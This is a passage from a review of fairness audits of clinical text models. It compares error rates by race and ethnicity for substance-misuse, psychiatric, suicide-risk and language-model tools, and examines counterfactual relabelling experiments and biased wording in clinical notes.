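The questionnaire at Rush is an imperfect reference label. Afshar and colleagues analyzed errors using the scores before recalibration and found 1,091 stays where the classifier and the questionnaire disagreed. In 1,081 of them, the classifier had flagged a patient who screened negative. A reviewer read these patients' charts and judged opioid misuse at least probable in 533. Counting those 533 as true positives would lower the FPR from about 2% to 1%. But the reviewer included 345 of them because of earlier misuse in the record, while the screening question covered only the past year, so many of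 these patients may have answered truthfully.

The label affects the FNR differently, because the FNR's denominator includes only patients who disclosed drug use to staff. If Black and White patients differ in their willingness to disclose, the two FNRs are calculated on differently selected patients.

### What recalibration costs

Thompson and colleagues then recalibrated the trained classifier's output. This removed the gap in false negative rates, with what they describe as minimal changes in the groups' other error rates.

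That is plausible, but the false positive rate is a poor measure of the cost when almost nobody has the outcome. The sensitivity and PPV that Afshar and colleagues report for all patients at Rush imply roughly these counts at two thresholds:

| Threshold | Cases found, of 628 | False alarms | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 402 (64%) | 120 | 0.2% | 77% |
| 0.40 | 521 (83%) | 234 | 0.4% | 69% |

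The lower threshold finds 119 more cases and raises 114 more false alarms. The number of false alarms nearly doubles, but the FPR rises by only 0.2 percentage points because its denominator includes more than 53,000 stays. A hospital that made a similar change for Black patients alone could close a 15-point FNR gap while barely raising their FPR, but the addiction team would notice that a larger share of referrals were mistaken.

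A separate threshold for Black patients corrects an error only if the scores understated their risk. If the scores were already accurate, the hospital might still choose a separate threshold because it considers missed cases much worse than unnecessary consultations. In either case, the tool needs each patient's recorded race, and the hospital has to check the threshold on new patients, because one that equalizes false negative rates in one sample will not equalize them exactly in the next.

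### Classifiers for alcohol and other drugs

The Chicago researchers also built a classifier for unhealthy alcohol use. Among trauma inpatients, it underestimated risk for Hispanic patients compared with White patients. Among medical and surgical inpatients, it underestimated risk for Black patients compared with White patients, and for adults under 45 compared with older adults. When the same threshold applies to everyone, underestimating risk leads to missed cases. Pooling results across the hospital could hide both ethnic differences.

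The team later replaced the separate classifiers with SMART-AI, a single model for misuse of alcohol, opioids and other drugs. Afshar, Sharma and colleagues (2022) developed it on 54,915 stays at Rush and tested it on 16,917 stays from 2020 (*Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm*). It uses only the notes from the first 24 hours, so that staff can still act during the stay. Its FNR was 18% to 19% for Black and White patients, and its FPR was 3% for both groups.

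The test set contained 1,023 stays with some form of misuse, enough to rule out a large gap. If each of the two groups had 400 of these stays, the margin of error for the gap in false negative rates would be about 5 points, so a true gap of 15 points would almost certainly have been visible.

The result seems to combine three outcomes that differ in difficulty, so it is still not a direct retest of the opioid classifier. SMART-AI missed 13% of opioid misuse, 23% of alcohol misuse and 40% of other drug misuse. Its reported alerts and PPVs imply about 6, 13 and 10 false alarms per 1,000 stays for these outcomes, a total close to the 3% FPR. A combined FNR depends partly on which substances a group uses. Suppose that 80% of one group's cases involve opioids and 20% alcohol, with FNRs of 15% and 25%. In another group, the proportions are reversed and the FNRs are 13% and 23%. The model has a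 higher FNR for the first group on both substances, but its combined FNR is lower for that group, at 17% compared with 21%.

Both audits at Rush also leave out patients whom nobody screened. Staff screened 54% of stays in 2020. In the earlier period, unscreened patients were older and more often died in hospital or left against medical advice. Since the Black patients whom the opioid classifier missed were particularly ill, leaving out many very ill patients could hide part of a gap.

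The reason for the much smaller gap in the newer tool is uncertain. SMART-AI was trained on Rush patients and their questionnaire answers, whereas the opioid classifier was trained on Loyola patients and chart reviews. Local training data may have narrowed the gap, but the outcomes, years and thresholds also differed.

### Psychiatric readmission

Psychiatric records test note-reading models harder because psychiatric diagnosis depends more on what patients say and how clinicians describe it. *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?* (Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi, 2019) used 4,214 notes from 3,202 patients at a New England hospital to predict psychiatric readmission within 30 days. Its methods were similar to those of the 2018 mortality study, which Chen also led. The researchers trained a logistic regression on word counts, averaged the results over 50 random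 splits, and compared the groups with Tukey's range test.

Black patients had the highest error, but the differences between racial groups were not statistically significant. Each test set had only about 840 notes, and the researchers describe the data as racially imbalanced, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gap. They also compared only overall error, which can be the same for two groups even when one has more missed readmissions and the other has more false alarms.

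Error differed significantly by insurance type. It was highest for privately insured patients in predictions of psychiatric readmission, and for publicly insured patients in predictions of death in the Boston intensive care data.

Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi suggest that notes are more informative about patients who use a setting regularly, namely publicly insured patients in intensive care and privately insured patients in the psychiatric hospital. But these groups had the highest error, when they should have lower error if their notes are more informative. Base rates, which also affect overall error, are a simpler explanation because publicly insured patients died more often and privately insured patients were readmitted more often.

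Topics related to anxiety and chronic pain were more prominent in White patients' notes, while psychosis was more prominent in those of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. A model that associates psychosis with readmission would tend to give these three groups higher scores. That would be appropriate if the notes reflect real differences in illness, but it would produce false positives if clinicians diagnose psychosis too readily in some groups.

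### Suicide risk in veterans' notes

The US Department of Veterans Affairs ranks patients by suicide risk with REACH-VET, a logistic regression that uses structured records. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* (Dimambro, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether notes could improve on it. The study compared 2,842 veterans who died by suicide in 2017 or 2018 with 14,042 living veterans from the same facilities who had the same REACH-VET percentile. Its models used notes from 5 to 30 days before the death, or before a matching date for the living veterans. The models counted words, measured themes such as kinship and pleasure with ready-made word lists, or did both. The notes helped most among patients whom REACH-VET had placed at low or moderate risk.

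The racial composition of the sample suggests a problem with REACH-VET itself. If a given REACH-VET rank meant the same risk for everyone, the veterans who died by suicide and those who lived would have had a similar racial mix. Black veterans were 5.4% of those who died and 11.7% of those who lived, while White veterans were 83.5% and 77.7%. At the same rank, Black veterans were less than half as likely as White veterans to have died by suicide. Dimambro and colleagues describe this discrepancy as a limitation of REACH-VET. The discrepancy implies that the score overstates Black veterans' risk relative to White veterans', unless the death records miss more suicides among Black veterans. Overstating their risk would tend to raise their FPR.

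A model that also uses notes could correct some of this. It could also do so indirectly, by learning words that are more common in Black veterans' notes and lowering the score when they appear. The overall AUC would rise, but the model might miss more of the Black veterans who are in danger.

Error rates at the default threshold would not reveal such a problem. Among veterans in the highest risk tier, none of the three models flagged anyone after the researchers averaged the scores of each patient's notes, so every racial group had the same FNR (100%) and FPR (zero). Accuracy was 81% because 81% of these patients were living controls. To compare the groups usefully, the researchers would need a threshold at which the department would contact patients.

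Veterans Affairs uses STORM to select patients for case review by their risk of overdose or a suicide-related event. *Differences in adverse outcomes across race and ethnicity among veterans* (2023) similarly found that patients from different racial and ethnic groups could have similar STORM scores but clinically meaningful differences in risk, which is a finding about calibration rather than error rates.

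### A language model for psychosis risk

*Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on interview transcripts rather than clinical notes, and reports false positive and false negative rates by ethnicity. The transcripts came from interviews with 373 people, 78% of whom were at clinical high risk of psychosis. The models rated the severity and frequency of up to 15 kinds of symptom, such as hearing voices, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of trained interviewers. Because the models read the participants' own words, differences in how clinicians write notes could not have caused any gap between ethnic groups.

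The most accurate model, Llama-3.3-70B, flagged 93% of the visits at which a participant met the high-risk criteria, but also 42% of the other visits. The researchers drew 2,000 bootstrap samples to estimate how each ethnic group differed from White participants. The table gives the smallest and largest gaps they report.

| Measure | Smallest gap (95% interval) | Largest gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
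| Sensitivity | Asian: 1 point (−9 to 11) | American Indian or Alaska Native: 8 points (−15 to 25) |
| FPR | Black: 1 point (−2 to 4) | More than one race: 2 points (−1 to 5) |

Zhu and colleagues call the ethnic disparities small. The intervals support this for false positives but not for missed cases, because the sensitivity interval for American Indian or Alaska Native participants includes differences of 15 points in one direction and 25 in the other.

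The false positive result also applies to individual symptoms, while a clinic would act on the overall result for each person. Small gaps can grow when a model combines many ratings. Suppose the false positive rate per symptom is 5% in one group and 7% in another, the errors are independent, and one positive symptom is enough for a flag. Over ten symptoms, the model would wrongly flag 40% of the first group and 52% of the second, widening the gap from 2 percentage points to 12.

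The model's worst errors suggest one way an ethnic gap could arise. Experts examined the 15 cases where its ratings were furthest from the interviewers'. In just over half, the model had treated an unusual but normal experience, such as mistrust after a bad experience, as a symptom. People who have faced discrimination may describe more experiences of this kind, which could lead to more false positives among them. But 15 cases are too few to test this.

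Differences between the study's sites were much larger than those between ethnic groups. At 58% of the sites, sensitivity was more than 10 percentage points above or below the figure for Melbourne, the largest site. Some of this is chance, since many sites were small, but Hartford's sensitivity was 38 points lower than Melbourne's, with an interval of 11 to 66 points, which excludes zero. If the ethnic mix also varies by site, an overall comparison of ethnic groups could hide a gap or create one. An auditor would need to compare ethnic groups within each site, which leaves even fewer people in each group.

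### Language models that extract symptoms and drug use

Other recent studies used language models to extract information from real clinical notes, but the ethnic groups in them were often too small to compare. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models to find 13 symptoms, including seizures and suicidal ideation. They tested the models on 23 patients with a nerve stimulator and six other surgical patients. The surgical data included only one Asian and two Black patients.

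The researchers describe their comparison by race as exploratory and acknowledge that they resampled notes rather than patients. With 10 to 15 notes per patient, this method can produce an interval even for a group with only one Asian patient. That interval reflects only how much the model's performance varied across that patient's notes, so it can't be used to estimate performance for other Asian patients.

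Saquand, Naderalvojoud and colleagues (2026), in *Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes*, combined a BERT-type encoder with a network of related medical terms. They tested the model on notes from 106 patients, which four annotators had labelled by hand. Its F1 score was 1.00 for Black patients and 0.63 for White patients. But Black patients made up only 3.8% of the whole cohort, so the test set probably contained about four of them.

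The model also had a higher F1 score for Hispanic patients than for non-Hispanic patients (0.82 vs. 0.64, p = 0.02). This was one of nine subgroup comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for multiple testing. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. Since F1 combines sensitivity and PPV, the difference doesn't show whether the model missed fewer symptoms in Hispanic patients or raised fewer false alarms.

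A larger test set can still include few patients from some ethnic groups. *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods* (2025) compared language models with older software for extracting symptoms of COVID-19, using a test set of 299 patients. About 4% of the patients with recorded ethnicity were Hispanic, or at most 12 people, and fewer would have had any particular symptom.

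*Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* (2024) used 11,576 test records in its fairness analysis, but the cancer registry did not record ethnicity. The researchers used software to guess it from each patient's name. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller because they mix the groups. For example, if 20% of the people labelled as each of two groups actually belong to the other, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6 points.

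*Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* shows that a language model can have a large error-rate gap on real notes, although the gap it reports is by age. On discharge summaries from an Australian hospital, Llama-3's sensitivity was 54% for patients aged 52 or older (95% interval 33% to 71%) and 88% for younger patients (82% to 94%). Many of the cases it missed involved past drug use or subtle wording.

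An age gap of this size could produce an ethnic gap. Suppose that 60% of drug users in one ethnic group and 30% in another are 52 or older, and that the model is equally sensitive for both groups at any given age. It would miss 32% of cases in the first group and 22% in the second. An auditor would have to compare ethnic groups within each age band to tell whether age explains the gap.

### Comparing the tools

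| Study | Text | Result by race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues: opioid misuse | Hospital notes | FNR 32% for Black and 17% for White patients |
| Afshar and colleagues: SMART-AI | Notes from first 24 hours | FNR 18–19% and FPR 3% for both Black and White patients |
| Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi: readmission | Psychiatric notes | No significant difference in overall error |
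| Zhu and colleagues: psychosis risk | Interview transcripts | FPR gaps of 1–2 points; sensitivity gaps of 1–8 points with wide intervals |
| Thakkar and colleagues: symptoms | Hospital notes | Too few patients to compare |
| Saquand and colleagues: symptoms | Cancer patients' notes | Higher F1 for Hispanic patients; no significant difference by race |

The evidence for an ethnic gap in missed cases is strongest for the opioid classifier. SMART-AI's results suggest that tools that look for substance misuse in notes can avoid such a gap. The other studies neither confirm nor rule out gaps of a similar size, because they either measured only overall performance or had too few minority patients with the outcome.

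The substance misuse audits were more informative largely because they had more cases. Rush screened tens of thousands of inpatients with a questionnaire, which identified hundreds of Black and White patients with the outcome. The symptom studies relied on experts to label notes by hand, which is slow and limited how many patients they could test. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* (2026), a review of these tools, concludes that the evidence on fairness is most developed for opioids, though fairness evaluations remain uncommon. The review found an AI screening tool in clinical use only for opioid misuse.

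## Experiments that change the wording of notes

To test whether a patient's stated ethnicity changes a model's prediction, researchers give the model the same note twice, changing only the words that state the ethnicity. Audits can't show this because they compare different patients. On average, predictions usually change by no more than a few percentage points. But models can also infer race from notes that never mention it, which these experiments don't test.

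### The same note with a different label

Researchers can insert, swap or delete a phrase such as "African American" in a note while leaving everything else, including symptoms and vital signs, unchanged. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a typical version, in which the model receives an emergency case with no background information, then the same case with exactly one added phrase, such as a statement that the patient needs an interpreter.

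This design largely avoids the problem of small groups. Even if few patients in a test set are Asian, a researcher can relabel every patient in it as Asian. Each patient is also compared with themselves, which removes most of the chance variation between groups.

However, the experiment does not measure an error-rate gap. In a made-up example, a hospital tests two models on 200 Black and 200 White patients, half of whom in each group have had a heart attack. Every note states the patient's ethnicity. Among patients who had a heart attack, staff recorded chest pain for 80 White and 60 Black patients, and only breathlessness for another 20 Black patients. Among patients who did not, staff recorded chest pain for 10 White and 6 Black patients, and only breathlessness for another 4 Black patients. Model 1 flags every note that mentions chest pain. Model 2 also flags notes that mention breathlessness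 and contain the word "Black".

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| FNR, Black patients | 40% | 20% |
| FNR, White patients | 20% | 20% |
| FPR, Black patients | 6% | 10% |
| FPR, White patients | 10% | 10% |
| Black patients whose prediction changes if "Black" becomes "White" | 0 of 200 | 24 of 200 |

Model 1's predictions do not depend on the ethnicity stated in a note, but it misses twice as many heart attacks among Black patients. Model 2's predictions change when a note includes the word "Black", and it satisfies equalized odds because this change makes up for symptoms that staff did not record. A hospital that relied only on the relabelling test, which checks whether predictions change when the stated ethnicity is changed, would wrongly choose Model 1.

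### Ethnicity inserted into intensive care notes

In *What Do You See in this Patient?* (2021), van Aken, Herrmann and Löser found that stating a patient's ethnicity barely changed the average predicted risk of death. They tested three BERT-type models, trained on MIMIC-III, on 9,829 admission notes. They edited every note to describe a White patient, then an African American patient, and so on. The table gives the average predictions.

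| Ethnicity in the note | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 24.3% | 12.0% |
| White | 32.9% | 23.5% | 11.9% |
| African American | 32.9% | 23.9% | 11.6% |
| Hispanic | 33.1% | 23.7% | 11.8% |
| Asian | 33.0% | 23.8% | 11.8% |

Compared with a note that mentions no ethnicity, the largest change in predicted risk is 0.8 percentage points, and the largest difference between two ethnicities is 0.4 points. The order of the groups also varies by model. CORe predicted the lowest risk for White patients, BioBERT for African American patients, and PubMedBERT for both groups equally. The paper reports no confidence intervals.

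Predicted risk differs far more between models than between ethnicities within any one model. About 11.5% of adult admissions in MIMIC-III ended in death, so PubMedBERT and CORe seem to overstate the risk for everyone, which is a much larger error than a shift of 0.4 points. However, the average shift can be small even when the predictions for individual notes change more. If a label raised the predicted risk by 5 points in half of the notes and lowered it by 5 points in the rest, the average would not change.

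Predicted diagnoses were more sensitive to the ethnicity stated in the note. PubMedBERT predicted a higher probability of hypertension and drug abuse when the note contained "African American", and of unspecified anaemia when it contained "Hispanic". CORe and BioBERT lowered the probability of many diagnoses for African American patients, which van Aken and colleagues consider potentially harmful. The paper shows these shifts only as colours on a heat map, so readers cannot tell how many more cases the models would miss.

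The researchers also chose not to check the predictions against the recorded outcomes, arguing that the records reflect past bias and show only one of several courses the patient's care could have taken. The experiment therefore gives no false positive or false negative rates. The effect of mentioning ethnicity would probably be smaller in a real hospital than in the test, because clinicians mention it only occasionally and the test put it in every note.

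The three models had the same architecture and were trained on the same hospital notes. They differed only in the text used for pretraining. Their AUCs for mortality were almost the same (0.83 to 0.84), so a hospital that compared them by AUC would not have noticed that ethnicity affected their predictions differently.

### Race in notes that never mention it

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam and colleagues removed words such as "African-American", "Black", "Caucasian" and "White" from nursing notes on about 28,000 patients in Boston and 30,000 at Columbia. At Columbia they also removed neighbourhoods, area codes and hospital names that could indicate race. They then trained models to tell Black patients from White patients. The best model had an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 at Columbia, and it did nearly as well among patients who had the same illness or were in the same type of unit.

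Information about a patient's race is spread over many words in the notes. "Sickle", "asthma" and the abbreviation for hypertension predicted that a patient was Black, while "reddened", "pale" and "husband" predicted that a patient was White. Some of these words reflect differences in illness, and others may reflect how clinicians describe patients. When the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUC for predicting race fell only to 0.73.

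Forty-two physicians also tried to identify patients' race from ten redacted Boston notes, five about Black patients and five about White patients. They were right 54% of the time, and said they were guessing in about three-quarters of their answers. They correctly identified 70% of White patients but 37% of Black patients, mostly because they tended to guess "White".

The survey supports the conclusion that a physician who reads a redacted note usually can't tell the patient's race. A physician who reviews the words behind a model's prediction may therefore not notice that they indicate race. The survey does not show that models are better than physicians at the task, because the researchers deliberately chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had classified wrongly and two on which it was unsure. The model would also have been right on only about half of these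 ten notes.

### What deleting race achieves

Adam and colleagues used a simulation to test whether this hidden information could affect treatment. They took the notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly assigned half of these patients a condition that needed treatment, such as acute pain. They then simulated treatment decisions that favoured White patients. In one version, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received the treatment. They trained a logistic regression to predict treatment from the redacted notes and whether the patient had the condition.

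The model recommended treatment less often for Black patients, although it was not given their race. A 10-point gap in the training decisions led to a gap of about 3 points in its recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to one of nearly 10 points. These figures do not apply to real hospitals. The simulated treatment depended only on the condition and race, so race was the only useful thing the model could learn from the notes. In real hospitals, notes also contain clinical reasons for treatment, which could make the gap smaller or larger.

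Deleting race from notes therefore does not ensure that a model recommends treatment equally across ethnic groups. It stops the model from reacting to the deleted words, so the model will pass any test that inserts them, provided the hospital's software also deletes them during the test. But the simulated model would pass that test too, and it still recommended less treatment for Black patients.

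Removing more words would eventually make race harder to infer from the notes, but some of the words that indicate race are symptoms and diagnoses that a model needs. In "Hurtful Words", adversarial debiasing did not reduce the gaps in missed cases either, and in the colorectal cancer study, leaving race out worsened calibration for Black patients. A hospital may still have good reasons to delete race from notes, but it would then have to measure error rates in each group, which requires keeping a record of patients' ethnicity separate from the model's input.

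### Language models and patient identity

Large language models can answer questions about a written case without further training, so researchers can repeat the relabelling experiment on a much larger scale. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write 500 emergency cases. They made 24 versions of each case, one with no label and 23 that each had a different social or demographic label. They then asked nine other models four questions about each version, on urgency, further tests, the level of care and the need for a mental health assessment.

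The effect of race on urgency was small. Across all nine models, labelling a patient Black or Native American raised the urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two extra urgent ratings per 100 cases. Only two models showed any significant difference in urgency for any label. Other labels and questions produced much larger effects. For example, GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for patients described as unhoused.

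The statistical tests may have missed some small differences. Omar and colleagues compared each label with the control as if the two sets of patients were independent, although both contained the same 500 cases. Comparing the two versions of each case directly would have been more sensitive.

The published version of the study was larger, with 1,000 cases, 32 variations and more than 1.7 million answers, according to the review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Cases labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ more often led to recommendations for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. The pattern remained after correction for multiple testing, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study compared these answers with those for the unlabelled case, not with a correct answer, so an extra urgent rating could be a false positive or could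 correct a false negative.

### A radiology test with known answers

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 quiz cases with known diagnoses from the journal *Radiology*. The researchers made versions of each case with four ethnic labels and two sexes. The models diagnosed every version, either from text alone or from the medical history and the images. The researchers tried three wordings of the instructions and ran everything three times.

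For each type of input, there were 108 comparisons between ethnic groups, 36 per model. With text, GPT-5 had no significant differences, Claude had three and Gemini had one. The largest was Gemini's, with 54.0% of diagnoses correct for Asian men and 57.3% for Black men. With images, each model had two significant differences.

The results of Horiuchi and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that the models are racially biased. They ran 216 tests at the 5% level without correcting for multiple testing and found ten significant differences, when about 11 would be expected by chance. They also point out that Black patients had the lower accuracy in four of the ten. Five of the ten differences involved Black patients, and a split at least this unfavourable to them would occur almost one time in five if each direction were equally likely.

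The GPT-5 text result is more informative than most findings of no significant difference because its confidence intervals rule out differences of more than about 4 percentage points. The intervals are this narrow because each group's estimate uses all 286 cases. The result applies only to the effect of the label, since the symptoms and findings were the same under every label.

The researchers found no significant differences when they told the models to think step by step. They suggest that this instruction may reduce bias, but they compared the number of significant results under each set of instructions, not the sizes of the differences. The quiz cases were also public before the models were trained, so the models may have seen the answers.

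### Rewording as a control

Language models sometimes change their answers when a case is reworded. Yang, Levy and colleagues measured this in *Compared to What?* (2026), using 919 medical exam cases. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%. The difference between these rates was not statistically significant, so most of the changes after the gender swap could be due to rewording in general rather than to gender.

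A repeat of an earlier study of pain treatment gave a similar result for race. Five demographic comparisons were significant, but in four of them a control that only changed the wording also had a significant effect. Repeating the same prompt to measure random variation is not an adequate control. In a separate experiment on gender and writing style, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the variation between runs of the same prompt, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of rewording.

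Larger edits also change more answers. Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers on whether patients could manage at home when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and 14% when it altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a control that changes about as many words as the ethnic label does.

Adding a phrase to a note may have an effect of its own, which could explain part of van Aken and colleagues' result, since mentioning any of the four ethnicities lowered the predicted risk of death in all three models. The differences between ethnicities were even smaller, and they are better evidence of the effect of ethnicity itself because each version of the note contains a similar phrase in the same place.

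Rewording works less well as a control for the direction of an effect. Suppose that changing "White" to "Black" alters 15 of 100 answers, 12 from "treat" to "do not treat" and three the other way. Rewording also alters about 15, but equally in both directions, so only the change of label reduces treatment, by nine patients in 100. Yang and colleagues tested direction separately in the pain study and found no significant effect of race in most of those tests. They also warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the medical meaning, which makes a real effect harder to detect. An effect may therefore exist even where their null results could not distinguish it from that of rewording.

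### Invented cases and real notes

Many of these experiments use short cases in which almost every word matters, but real notes are longer and contain much irrelevant detail. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this difference using 1,001 real admission notes from MIMIC-IV and a short version of each that listed only the patient's age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs. Eight language models predicted mortality from both versions. Changing one vital sign, such as heart rate, altered 4.4% of predictions on the real notes and 21.9% on the short versions.

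These figures concern vital signs, but an ethnic label may also have more influence in a short case. If so, experiments with invented patients overstate how much the same label in a hospital note would change a model's output.

Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues also changed the ethnicity in the notes. The average effect was small, although most models predicted longer intensive care stays for Black patients and shorter stays for White patients and for Asian and Pacific patients. Changing gender or ethnicity altered up to 23% of predictions. On average, however, the models placed only 29% of real notes in the correct length-of-stay category, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four equally common categories. Predictions this weak can change easily, so the 23% figure is little guide to how a model accurate enough to use would behave.

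Invented cases can also understate the problem because they omit other information about race that real notes contain. Omar and colleagues had two physicians check 200 of their cases, partly to ensure that no social or demographic clues remained. Without such clues, the effect of the label is easy to isolate, but the cases also lack the indirect signals that allowed models to identify race in redacted nursing notes. A model could give the same answers to these cases whatever the label and still make more errors for Black patients in a hospital, as Model 1 does in the heart attack example.

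If a researcher changes "Black" to "White" in a real note but leaves the patient's illnesses, family details and descriptions of skin as they were, the new note may describe an unusual patient. The model's output might then change because of the unusual combination rather than the ethnicity itself. Changing the associated details too would change the clinical content, so no edit can avoid both problems.

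Researchers still often use invented cases. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) created 100 for *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*. The published version of Omar's study is better in this respect because, according to the trade publication TechTarget, half of its 1,000 cases were real.

### Damaged notes

Researchers can also damage notes to see whether predictions get worse in some groups than in others. *Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes* (Koo, 2025) did this with the discharge summaries of 8,000 patients in MIMIC-IV. Koo removed laboratory values, duplicated earlier notes, replaced words with others that sound the same, or added character errors like those scanning software makes. Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4o-mini predicted the diagnoses at each patient's next visit.

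The damage made almost no difference overall. Gemini's first ten predictions included 47.9% of the true diagnoses with the original notes and 47.8% to 48.1% with the damaged ones. No group's average true positive or false positive rate moved by more than about 0.3 percentage points. The reported figures therefore do not support Koo's conclusion that minority groups had less stable error rates and that small samples do not explain the difference.

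The confidence intervals were wider for minority groups, but they were also wider with the original notes, by almost exactly the amount expected from sample size. An interval's width is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so we can predict the widths for other groups from the width for White patients. The table shows these predictions for Gemini's true positive rate on the original notes, with each width as a percentage of the rate.

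| Group | Patients | Reported width | Width predicted from sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5,742 | 2.8% | (reference) |
| Black | 1,153 | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| Hispanic/Latino | 381 | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Other | 263 | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Asian | 240 | 14.6% | 13.9% |
| Unknown | 221 | 14.7% | 14.5% |

Koo's true positive rates are also only about 8%, which is hard to reconcile with finding nearly half of the diagnoses. These rates are useful for comparing damaged with undamaged notes, but an auditor should not convert them into false negative rates.

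*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that language models cope well with incomplete information, finding them more robust than conventional machine learning when emergency triage data were missing. But experiments that damage every group's notes equally cannot show the gaps that could arise when one group's notes lose more information than another's, as would happen if staff took shorter histories from patients who need an interpreter. To test this, researchers would have to remove information from one group's notes at the rate staff actually omit it, and compare the false negative rates before and after.

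## Studies of how notes and outcome labels are recorded

Staff decide what to write about a patient, which tests to order and which diagnoses to enter before a model processes the record. If they do this differently for different ethnic groups, the notes will be unequal, and so may the labels an auditor uses to count the model's errors. Several large studies have found racial differences in the wording of notes, but there is little evidence that the wording causes error-rate gaps. Label errors are the more serious problem because they can prevent an audit from detecting a gap.

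### Negative descriptions of patients

Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, searched 40,113 history and physical notes on 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical centre for 15 words such as "refuse", "agitated" and "noncompliant". Some uses are not negative, such as "a non-compliant balloon" for a piece of equipment, so they labelled 6,818 sentences by hand and trained a classifier to identify the negative ones. After adjustment for age, insurance, illness and other factors, a Black patient's odds of having a negative descriptor were 2.54 times a White patient's (95% interval 1.99 to 3.24). The ratio was 2.88 when they excluded patients with delirium, substance use or mental health diagnoses. The absolute difference was about six more negative notes per 100 patients.

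*A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* (Tabaie, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) extended the same word list and applied it to notes on 9,302 women who gave birth at two hospitals in Washington, DC. The notes contained negative descriptors for 444 women, of whom 313 were Black and 45 White, and Black women had higher odds of being described this way after adjustment. So did women who later had a severe complication or a readmission, which suggests that some of these words carry information about the outcome.

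The largest study, *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025), searched 13 million notes from one health system for language that casts doubt on what patients say, such as "claims", "insists" or "poor historian". The adjusted odds of such language were 1.29 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, 0.85 times as high for Asian patients and about the same for Hispanic patients. But terms for drug-seeking were less common in Black patients' notes than in White patients' notes.

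In intensive care, the difference looks much smaller. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Echoes of Biases*, counted 33 keywords in MIMIC-III and found at least one in 24.2% of notes on Black patients and 22.4% of notes on White patients. But their list includes "compliance", "narcotics" and "user", and they counted every occurrence regardless of meaning, so neutral uses probably shrink the difference. Copied text can exaggerate a difference. In MIMIC-III, the word "rude" occurs 36 times in notes on 81 admissions of older Black men with septicaemia, and once in notes on 712 admissions of comparable White men. All 36 come from one sentence that staff copied from note to note.

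| Study | Language counted | How common | Black compared with White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Negative descriptors, checked in context | 8.2% of patients | Odds ratio 2.54 |
| Tabaie and colleagues | Negative descriptors, checked in context | 4.8% of patients | Higher adjusted odds |
| Beach and colleagues | Words undermining credibility, checked in context | 0.8% of notes | Odds ratio 1.29 |
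| Liu and colleagues | 33 keywords in any context | 21.5% of notes | 24.2% and 22.4% of notes |

The share of notes flagged depends heavily on which expressions are counted. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* also counted conventional expressions of doubt and found them in most of its 54,936 admission notes, again more often for Black than for White patients.

These studies can't fully separate a clinician's attitude from a patient's behaviour. Sun and colleagues point out that "noncompliant" may reflect a patient's money problems or distrust of doctors. An experiment can separate the two better, because researchers can show clinicians the same symptoms in patients of different race and gender and compare the resulting notes. Fairfax and Wilder (2026), in *Race and gender disparities in mental health documentation in primary care*, use video vignettes, which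 allow this kind of comparison.

### From wording to missed cases and false alarms

A negative word can raise a group's FPR if the model associates it with the outcome and staff use it more often for group members who don't have the outcome. Omissions can raise the FNR. A clinician who doubts a patient's account of pain may record fewer symptoms, which gives the model less evidence of the outcome. Among older MIMIC-III patients with septicaemia or coronary disease, the odds that the notes mention an opioid painkiller are about 30% lower for Black patients. That may reflect less treatment, less documentation or both.

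Rare words can have only a limited direct effect, since a word can't change a prediction unless it is in the note. This limit doesn't apply to omissions. In Beach and colleagues' data, the share of notes that undermined credibility was about 0.4 percentage points higher for Black than for White patients. Even if every such note produced a false positive, the words would add only about 0.4 points to the FPR gap.

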